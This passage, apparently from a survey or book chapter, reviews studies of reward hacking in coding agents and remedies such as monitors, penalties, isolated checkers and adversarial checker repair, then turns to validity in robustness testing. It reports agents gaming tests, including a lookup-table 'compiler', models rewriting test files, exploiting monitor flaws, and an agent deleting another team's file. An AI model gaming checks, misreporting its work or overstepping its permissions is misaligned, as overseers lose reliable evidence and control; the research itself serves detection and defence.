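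### Larger programs have larger gaps

The contest problems need only short programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 larger tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while one held-out query may need all three. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The measure is

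gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied much more. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had larger gaps on average between visible and held-out scores, which fits the argument that weaker models rely more on shortcuts. Even the strongest models tested had a gap, though stronger models have since come out.

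The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Some of the gap came from plain exploitation. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up when asked to compile. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run compared candidates only by their visible scores, so it chose the table. The experiment used no reinforcement learning,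 which shows that selecting the best score can be enough to favour an exploit.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

An honest but imperfect programmer could also leave a gap. Suppose every feature works alone, and each connection between two features has a 90% chance of working. A held-out test that needs three independent connections then passes 73% of the time (0.9³), a gap of 27 points without any attempt to exploit the tests.

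Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on this by adding harder visible tests that combined features. The gap on the database task then fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the tests required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. In those cases the agents probably couldn't write programs whose features worked together, even when the tests required it. The gap is therefore a better measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents exploit them.

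### One per cent of bad examples

A puzzle with an exact answer avoids this uncertainty. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a language model has to reach a target number by combining all the numbers it is given with arithmetic. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can rewrite both. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, but its result is never used in training. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the test but doesn't solve the puzzle.

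The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight models without any other preparation. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

They then repeated the training, but before reinforcement learning began, each smaller model learned to imitate example solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. This extra step is common in practice. The researchers kept only examples that passed the test, but these included some in which o4-mini couldn't find a solution and cheated, for example by making the test always report success. Such cases made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples.

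The models still hacked in almost no attempts when reinforcement learning started, but within 100 training steps, models that had previously resisted began to exploit the test. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended with hacking rates above 96% and solved fewer puzzles as they hacked more. Llama3.1-8B received the same examples but hardly ever hacked, so the effect depends on the model.

Group training helps explain how so few examples can matter. Training can only reinforce a hack that the model tries. Suppose a model hacks in one attempt in 100,000. With eight attempts per group, only about one group in 12,500 contains a hack. If the examples raise the rate to 1.2%, about 9% of groups contain one. A hack that is the only success in its group gets a large weight, as in the kernel example.

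For smaller models, the proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B hacked in less than 20% of attempts after seeing the full set, but in about 80% after seeing only 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were hacks. The smaller set contained fewer hacks, but they made up a larger share of the examples. When the share was 10% or 20%, the model reached about the same rate sooner.

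### When training produces little hacking

Reinforcement learning with a weak checker doesn't always lead to hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable checker. Each problem also has a secure checker, and the difference between the two rewards measures hacking. The group tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8 and 14 billion parameter ones. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were explicitly prompted to look for exploits.

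In one training run, the difference between the rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that difference overstated the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed.

The researchers then trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested the models on the other 13 types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

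The Qwen3-8B model that Khalifa and colleagues trained hacked almost every time, but it had first seen examples of hacking. Without them, it didn't learn to hack in their experiment either. A difference in the loopholes may also help explain the different results. In the number puzzle, one change to the test file works for every problem. With 26 types of checker, an exploit that works on one problem may fail on the next, so the model learns less from each success. Neither team tested this second explanation.

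### Leaky tests with almost no effect on average

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how ordinary gaps in a test suite affect training. The study was preregistered, meaning that Zhang fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained two versions of a small language model to write short Python programs. One version earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, and Zhang ran the training five times for each version.

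After 400 steps, Zhang tested both versions on 292 other tasks, using the larger test suites. The version trained on the larger suites scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any difference of up to 1.5 points as minor.

During training, however, programs often earned a reward by passing the original tests when they would have failed the larger suites. Zhang had sampled programs from the untrained model to find where this would happen, and classed 77 tasks as leaky and 173 as clean. On the leaky tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the clean ones.

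Some tests in the larger suites reject correct code or use inputs that the task doesn't allow, so not every false pass was a wrong program. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. Counting every false pass as wrong would have roughly doubled that figure.

So training rewarded more than a thousand wrong programs and the model ended up hardly any worse. Both can be true because a reward for a wrong program does harm only if it changes what the model does on other tasks. Several findings suggest that it mostly didn't:

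- The untrained models already made the same errors. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors and found 9 of them at least as often among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained ones'.
- The share of false passes stayed at about 15% throughout training, and it didn't grow when Zhang doubled the number of steps.
- The errors didn't come from one reusable trick. The largest group contained 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different, and a search found no signs of deliberate hacking.
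- Many groups contained correct programs as well as false passes. Both earned the same reward, so training didn't favour the wrong ones. In only about 12% of the groups with any success was every success a false pass.

An average over many tasks can also hide harm to a few. The version trained on the larger suites was 1.60 points ahead on the 47 held-out tasks that Zhang classed as leaky, and 0.03 points ahead on the 81 clean tasks from the same collection. The 1.60-point lead adds only about 0.26 points to an average over all 292 tasks. It may not be real, because five tasks account for most of it and two other models didn't clearly reproduce it. The models in all these experiments were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

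The low average is less reassuring for an adversarial agent. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned no more than a correct one, and an error on one task was of little use on another. The tester's agent, by contrast, changes the report more often when it breaks functions, and it could reuse an edit, such as shortening a loop, on many of them. If the tests miss that edit, the situation is closer to the number puzzle, where hacking grew quickly.

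### Recent models

Rates also differ greatly between current models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs.

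Small differences between these rates mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and an agent that cheated in just one of five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by this kind of noise. That difference also shows that frequent hacking isn't inevitable in capable models, although we can't tell from the tracker which part of a model's training was responsible.

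### Why the rates aren't comparable

Gray Swan's 62.8% isn't comparable to the 96% from the number puzzle or the 27-point gap on large programs. The gap describes the tests that a program fails, and it doesn't mean that 27% of runs contained a hack.

Definitions of cheating differ too. Gray Swan's includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A comparison of visible and held-out tests wouldn't count this case, because it didn't involve test answers. Even with a single judge, changing the definition can change the rate severalfold. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions count.

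Reported rates also differ because researchers divide by different sets of runs. On the clear problems in the same study, 4.2% of all Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Among only the programs that passed the visible tests, the rate was 8.7%.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. Gabor and colleagues note that METR found the model o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. They also compare their ambiguous problems with *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests are deliberately wrong. GPT-5 hacked on 44% of the ambiguous problems but on almost none of the impossible ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to store an answer that is correct, though not the only correct one, than an answer that is plainly wrong. The 44% is uncertain because there were only nine ambiguous problems.

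Some figures are explicitly minimum estimates. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for attempted cheating and warns that it may miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the rates AISI found for five models on cybersecurity tasks ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, including attempts that gained nothing. NIST, the US standards agency, also presents its counts as what its detection tool found, not as absolute rates for any model.

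Finally, how often a model cheats can depend heavily on its instructions and on what it sees its teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, so a model's low rate when working alone may not hold in a team.

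## Which remedies have been tested, and what do they cost?

When an agent exploits a weak check, the tester can improve the checker or change how training uses the checker's results. Either remedy can also penalise valid work. The published evidence comes from coding agents with no adversarial aim, and many teams report using a remedy but not how much it helped.

### Finding faulty test suites

Writing wrong code and checking whether it passes can reveal that a test suite is too weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A language model wrote patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass. Each patch ran against the project's own tests in an isolated environment, and in later rounds the model was given the reasons its earlier attempts had failed.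 A suite counted as faulty if at least one such patch passed.

By this measure, 14 of the 49 suites were faulty. The first round found nine and later rounds found five more, so a more persistent attacker might find others. In a second collection of tasks, with one attempt each, 4 of 16 suites were faulty. The count is accurate only if the patches are wrong, which a test run alone can't establish.

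Rajan also compared the scores of 134 AI systems on the same tasks. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the systems' success rate was 14 percentage points higher on those with faulty suites. The 95% interval, 11.8 to 16.5 points, may be too narrow because it treats the systems as independent even though they all attempted the same 49 tasks. The 14 tasks with faulty suites could also be easier in some way that the ratings missed.

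### Repairing the suites

A quality score then sorted the tasks into those to keep, repair or drop, and selected 11 for repair. The score is a weighted average of four measures, so a suite that had passed a wrong patch could still score well. At least two of the 14 faulty suites scored high enough to be kept without repair.

The repair loop works as follows:

1. A language model writes a new test that is meant to catch a wrong patch.
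2. The loop runs this test on the correct solution and discards it if the correct solution fails.
3. If the correct solution passes, a language-model judge assesses three times whether the test would catch the wrong patch, and the majority decides.
4. If the loop discarded the test, the model writes another.

The loop ends when the judge considers every known wrong patch caught, or after a fixed number of rounds. Rajan compared several versions:

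| Version | Tasks upgraded, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 10 |
| Judge and run on the correct solution, no retries | 3 |
| Judge, run on the correct solution, and retries | 9 |
| The same with one judgement instead of three | 8 |

The 10 in the first row is misleading. When Rajan ran eight of the tests the judge had approved, only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct solution, including one that expected a function to do the opposite of its job, and one couldn't run for technical reasons. In the full loop, 65 of 105 new tests (61.9%) failed on the correct solution, and training on such tests would give a correct program no reward.

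The 9 also needs some caution. The loop runs each new test on the correct solution but relies on the judge to decide whether the test would catch the wrong patch. Running the test on the wrong patch too would settle this with little extra computation. A test that accepts one correct solution may also reject another, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message. Model fees came to only $3.60, but Rajan didn't train a model on the repaired tasks, and the gain from doing so may not be large. In Zhang's preregistered experiment, much larger test suites improved the average score by only 0.20 points.

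### Attacking the checker before the agent does

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair the whole checker, including the software that runs the tests. One language model, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task. Another, the fixer, changes the checker to block what the hacker found. A third, the solver, then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes. The hacker can read the checker's code, which makes its attacks more precise than those of an agent that sees only the task.

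They built the new checkers with Gemini 3 Flash and tested them against stronger models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Benchmark and attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
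| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by checking each repair against a single reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and the check missed the error because the reference solution didn't load code that way. The tester would run the same risk if it checked a stricter test suite only against the original `arrange`, which would always pass even if the suite rejected many valid rewrites.

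### Format rules and static analysis

A format rule gives no reward to a submission that contains something forbidden or lacks something required. Baronio and colleagues gave 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators, because their model had been speeding up operations that take little compute and leaving the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. They didn't measure the rule's effect separately. The rule would also reject a program with an excellent kernel for the compute-heavy step if a trivial step still used PyTorch's functional operators.

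The tester could similarly forbid any change to a loop's range. This would block the shortened loop, but also the valid rewrite that changes the range to `range(1, n - i)` and adjusts the positions to match.

Static analysis examines how the parts of a program connect, without running it. Tehrani and colleagues start from the part of the program that the grader calls and collect every name it refers to, directly or through other functions. If no custom kernel is among them, the reward is 0. This catches a kernel that the program defines but never refers to. A kernel behind a condition that is never true would still pass, because its name appears in the code. Tehrani and colleagues don't report the effect of this analysis on its own.

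Liu and colleagues instead record which kernels run, and mark a program as incorrect if none do. They run each program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one program had skipped the real computation in one of them. Hacking on chained tasks fell from about 20% to 3% while their model trained with this check. Both methods reject a program that is faster only because it makes better use of existing operations. That is reasonable if the task is to write a kernel, but not if the user just wants faster code.

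A rule that suits one task can be wrong for another. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a kernel-writing system that rejects any program that modifies its inputs. The same rule would reject the original `arrange`, which is supposed to reorder the list it receives. The system's developers also instruct the agent to avoid shortcuts, but they don't count these instructions as enforcement.

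### Language-model judges

A judge can look for problems that no rule covers. Tehrani and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of known hacks and an extra category for unfamiliar ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge examines code that has passed the tests, and a submission it classes as a successful hack gets a reward of 0. Neither report measures the judge's effect.

Language-model judges can also find hacks that better tests miss. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests and corrected the speed comparison, then had two language models examine kernels independently. This still turned up six confirmed hacks.

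How well a judge works depends heavily on its instructions. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had a language model grade whole programs written from a description. They measured how often its choice of the best program, out of up to four, matched the choice made by the original project's tests. Early judges often read the code without running it. Some repaired a program's bugs before grading it, or excused failed tests. Successive instructions against such behaviour raised agreement from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. With the better instructions, the strongest model tested reached 70.4%.

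A judge can become a target of reward hacking. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave longer code higher scores, and the models learned to write more code. This didn't happen with a judge that operated the page in a browser. A judge may also reject correct code because it looks unusual.

### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

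If the checker runs where the agent works, the agent may be able to change it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore tests each patch in a separate environment. It also removes later versions of the project that could reveal the solution. *Multi-step SWE* runs its checker in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files. Most of its checkers also retest what the agent built in earlier steps, to catch any changes that break it.

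The Qwen Team provide some indirect evidence on how well isolation works. They removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it. Afterwards, attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, so retrieval still seemed to help. These are only associations; for example, agents may tamper mainly when they are already failing.

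Isolation can also reject legitimate solutions, for instance if a program needs a package that the agent installed only in its own environment. And it doesn't fix weak tests, so a sorting function with a shortened loop that passes them in the agent's environment will still pass them in a separate container.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Some remedies leave the loophole in place but change the training in ways meant to keep the model from learning to use it. A December 2025 experiment compared several such methods on Qwen3-4B, a small language model that was learning to solve programming problems. The model could earn its reward by writing a correct solution or by replacing the function that ran the tests. It hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training, and it hacked in about 79% after ordinary training.

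Two of the methods need a monitor, which is a procedure that flags suspected hacks. With a penalty, each flagged attempt loses as much reward as a correct solution earns. With screening, training discards flagged attempts, so they have no effect on the model. The researchers tried five monitors and trained the model three times with each combination:

- a perfect monitor, which knew whether each attempt was a hack;
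- the perfect monitor with some of its answers deliberately reversed, so that it was right 90% of the time;
- the same monitor with an accuracy of 70%;
- a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity;
- a language-model judge.

With the perfect monitor, hacking ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. The small rise under screening surprised the researchers, who attributed it to related behaviour that remained after the successful hacks were discarded, such as replacing the test function in a solution that was correct anyway. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without any loophole, and nobody has fully explained why.

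Penalties held up better than screening when monitors were imperfect. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught between 85% and 95% of hacks, and its penalties still protected against hacking. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, hacking emerged in two of the three runs. Across all five monitors, hacking ended above 20% in one of the 15 penalty runs and four of the 15 screening runs. With so few runs, a gap this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

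The one penalty run that failed shows why the size of the penalty matters. An attempt in the right format earned 0.5, passing the tests added 3, and the penalty was 3. The monitor was right 90% of the time, so the average hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong solution earned only 0.5, so training favoured the hack. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the hack's average to −0.1. But an honest, correct solution that the monitor wrongly flagged would then earn −0.5, less than an honest but wrong one.

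Screening fails in a different way, because wrongly discarding honest attempts increases the share of missed hacks in the training data. Suppose a batch has 256 attempts and the monitor misses ten hacks. Those hacks make up 4% of the data if training uses the whole batch, but 38% if the monitor discards so many honest attempts that only 26 attempts remain, including the ten hacks.

Less accurate monitors also led to worse programming, whichever method was used. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with penalties (interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under screening only wastes an honest attempt, while under a penalty it teaches the model to avoid whatever that attempt did. In some runs, the model also appeared to learn to exploit flaws in the monitor. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the runs that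 ended in hacking, but there were too few such runs to be sure of the cause.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. During training, researchers add an instruction telling the model that the shortcut is acceptable or even wanted. They remove the instruction afterwards, hoping the model has learned to take the shortcut only when someone has allowed it.

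In the same experiment, this gave modest and unreliable protection. In some runs the model rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, while in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective wording described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

Results varied widely between runs for the other methods too. Most runs either avoided hacking or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%. Three runs are too few to reliably tell a safe method from an unsafe one, because a method that fails in a third of runs still has a 30% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

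### Must the checker change with the agent?

The Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve. A checker only approximates what people want, partly because people can't state all of it in advance and often notice an omission only when something goes wrong. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the checker allows, and stronger agents find more of the gaps, so developers have to keep rebuilding the checker. A reply in an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, apparently from its authors, adds that each hack reveals something people wanted but hadn't stated. For example, the tester might not realise that other code relies on `arrange` changing its list until an agent returns a sorted copy instead.

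Their main evidence comes from a monitor that they updated throughout training. It examined the commands, network access and edits behind each solution, and penalised suspected shortcuts. After each stage, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The figures below are averages over three benchmarks of software tasks.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
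|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points while honest success rose by 20, so a team that watched only the total would have rejected the better model. But the Qwen Team used the same monitor to apply penalties and to count honest successes, so any shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as honest. They also didn't train a model with a fixed monitor for comparison, so the results support monitoring but don't show that updating the monitor was necessary.

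Zhong and colleagues tested more directly whether a repaired checker can withstand stronger agents. On KernelBench, a checker they had repaired using a weaker model blocked every recorded attack by two stronger ones. On Terminal Bench, 17% of attacks without hints still succeeded. The results probably differ because all the KernelBench tasks tested share one checker, which compares each kernel with a reference program, while Terminal Bench covers many kinds of task, each with its own tests. The KernelBench result covers only the attacks those models tried.

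The Qwen Team also cite Rice's theorem, a more general form of the undecidability result explained earlier. The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but a sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong program, is still possible because it can reject whatever it can't prove correct. The reward that Fang and colleagues built on Alive2 works this way. A stronger agent can't get a broken rewrite past such a checker unless the checker has a bug or the agent can tamper with it.

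Requiring proof means rejecting some valid work, such as the rewrites that Alive2 failed to prove. Stronger agents may write more rewrites that are too complicated to prove. Developers would then still have a reason to improve the checker, but they would be doing it to accept more valid work rather than to block new hacks.

A sound checker also enforces only what the specification covers. For `arrange`, the tester can require that the new version return the same value as the original and leave the list in the same state, for every list of whole numbers. An agent then gains nothing by breaking the sort. It could still choose names that look odd to a reviewer, or rename a parameter that other code refers to, because the specification covers neither.

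The tester's task is easier to specify than most of those the Qwen Team discuss, because the original function shows what the new one must do. Nobody can specify as exactly what makes a web page pleasant to use or what a film review means to its readers, so checkers for those tasks have to approximate. The case for rebuilding checkers as agents improve is much stronger there.

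## What happens to robustness measurements when invalid inputs are counted?

Many adversarial agents are built to test a system rather than to harm it. In the running example, the tester uses the agent's success rate to measure how easily harmless rewriting misleads the defect detector. A detector that the agent rarely fools counts as robust. But if some of the successes are broken functions, the rate no longer measures the detector's weakness to harmless rewriting.

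### Raw and valid success rates

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts, each on a different function, and changes the detector's report 60 times, but only 25 of those 60 functions still work. The raw success rate, which counts every changed report, is 60%. The valid success rate, which counts a changed report only if the function still works, is 25%. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the same two measures for tables of data and call the second the "feasible attack success rate".

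The other 35 are correct reports on broken functions, so a tester who publishes only the 60% figure makes the detector look more than twice as weak as the valid successes show.

The valid rate is only as good as the checker behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this problem for tests that try to make AI systems comply with harmful requests, where a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. If the judge recognises a share a of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share b of the failures, then on average

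reported rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge recognises 76% of successes and accepts 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Equal judge accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

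The same formula applies to the 60 changed reports. If the checker accepts 95% of working functions and 20% of broken ones, it passes about 0.95 × 25 + 0.2 × 35 = 31 of them. A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true number:

(31 − 0.2 × 60) / (0.95 − 0.2) ≈ 25

The chance of recording a false success also grows with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Suppose no valid rewrite of a function fools the detector, but one try in 100 produces a broken function that changes the detector's report and passes the checker. In 392 independent tries, the tester has the same 98% chance of recording at least one false success.

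### When a weak target looks safe

Discarding invalid results at the end stops them from inflating the attack's success rate, but the measured rate can then be too low if the search ignored validity. If training favoured the policy that always breaks the function, a perfect final check rejects everything it produces. The tester then reports a valid success rate of 0%, even though rewriting that preserves the function fools the detector 30% of the time.

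In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared more than 200 models on five datasets covering loans, web addresses, hospital patients, network traffic and malicious software. The models used five neural-network designs, with different training methods and kinds of added synthetic data. Each dataset had between 7 and 360 rules relating its fields. The researchers attacked the models with Constrained Adaptive Attack, which uses the rules to guide its search, and with attacks that ignored the rules. They counted an invalid result as a failed attack.

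On the loan data, the TabTransformer model recognised 69.5% of the loans it should reject. Attacks that ignored the rules left this figure unchanged, so the model seemed perfectly robust, but the attack that followed the rules reduced the figure to 7.9%. On the network data, the TabNet model scored 96.1% under attacks that ignored the rules and 0% under the attack that followed them.

Ignoring the rules also changed which models looked best. The table shows the share of phishing addresses still recognised by each of five models trained in the standard way without extra data.

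| Model | No attack | Attack ignores rules | Attack respects rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

The two models that look most robust in the third column are the least robust in the fourth. Someone who relied on the attacks that ignored the rules would choose RLN over STG, even though STG withstands the valid attack more than five times as often.

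The gap is sometimes smaller. After training on altered records, each design's two results on the phishing data differed by no more than 3 points, but VIME's two results on the loan data were still 65.5% and 10.4%. Simonetto and colleagues report no relation between the two measures under standard training. That claim seems slightly too strong, because their figures for the hospital data show a correlation of 0.62.

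### Both errors on one model

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a network traffic classifier on 1,000 records. They ran several general-purpose attack methods in their original form and again with added rules. The rules mainly concerned how a record stores categories. Each possible category has its own column, and exactly one of these columns must contain a 1 while the rest contain a 0.

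The most effective method changed the classifier's answer on 81.8% of the records without the rules and on 42.9% with them. Without the rules, columns that should have held 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739.

To account for such records, Silva and colleagues multiply the success rate by a weight that shrinks as the altered records move further from the originals. Here the weight was about 0.0014, which reduced the success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. This penalised rate doesn't show how many of the altered records were valid.

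Silva and colleagues then calculate a robustness score, which is 100 minus the average of three percentages: changed answers, records pushed into a chosen class, and relative loss of accuracy. The weight applies only to the first two. The worst-case score uses the most effective method for each percentage. They report the second and fourth scores below, and the other two follow from their formula and rates.

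| Methods | Treatment of invalid records | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| General methods without rules | Count in full | 12 |
| General methods without rules | Discounted | 73 |
| The same methods with rules | Rules applied | 56 |
| The same with rules, plus a method designed for tables | Rules applied | 13 |

Compared with the same methods run with rules, the model looks much weaker if invalid records are counted in full and stronger if they are discounted. With full counting, the additional method, which changed 89.2% of the answers, lowers the score from 56 to 13. The published difference between 73 and 13 therefore reflects both the rules and a better search. The published scores are 83 and 65 when averaged over all methods instead of taken from the worst case.

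The study covers one model with four input fields. Its rules also leave out most relations between fields, so a record that satisfies them may still describe traffic that could not occur.

### Training on unrealistic examples

Developers often train a target model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. Valid examples can be slow to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), a realistic altered malicious program took 45 seconds to produce, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic list of features. The researchers tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic attacks. The table gives each model's accuracy under a realistic attack.

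| Data | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, first dataset | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, second dataset | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, third dataset | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious software | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

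For text, the unrealistic examples contained misspellings such as "pKorly" for "poorly" and gave partial protection. The realistic ones came from TextFooler, although human readers have judged that many of its changes alter the meaning. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic examples worked as well as the realistic ones. For malicious software, the unrealistic examples made almost no difference. Another set of software examples, which obeyed known rules about the features but might not have matched any working program, didn't help either (75.8%).

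Dyrmishi and colleagues used four times as many unrealistic examples for text and for software, but the extra examples brought no further benefit, so the gap remained.

They attribute the differences to how closely the two kinds of example resemble each other. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved an input, and found about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, and 0.39 for software. The realistic software attack also made far larger changes. This explanation fits the results, but three domains are too few to establish it. The 95.2% may also partly reflect traces left by the editing software, since the same attack produced the training and test examples.

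Training on invalid examples can also make a model needlessly cautious. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) model training as a game between a spam filter and an adversary who alters messages to get past it. In one example, the adversary does better by sending random letters than by rewording the message, even though the letters can't deceive a reader. The filter is then trained to handle messages nobody would send. Benfield and colleagues therefore require altered messages to keep a minimum similarity to the original, and report that the resulting filters perform better on average than those trained against an unrestricted adversary.

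### What a robustness report should disclose

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report defines validity, describes the checker, gives its known error rates, and shows the results before and after filtering. For the 100 functions above, this might look as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of validity | Returns the same value as the original and leaves the input list in the same state |
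| Checker | Comparison with the original on 1,000 random lists of up to 100 whole numbers |
| Known error rates | Rejects 5% of working functions and accepts 20% of broken ones |
| Attempts | One for each of 100 functions |
| Before filtering | 60 changed reports |
| After filtering | 31 accepted by the checker, or about 25 after correcting for its errors |

The report should also include whether the search took validity into account. Without that information, a low evasion rate after filtering could mean either that the detector is robust or that the search mostly produced invalid inputs.

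*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* reports success rates before and after filtering out invalid inputs. For one defect-detection model, the researchers could run and compare 1,538 of the 1,742 eligible functions (88.3%). Among these, 98.6% of the altered functions kept the original's behaviour in the test. The success rate was 98.8% before filtering and 97.6% after excluding the altered functions that behaved differently.

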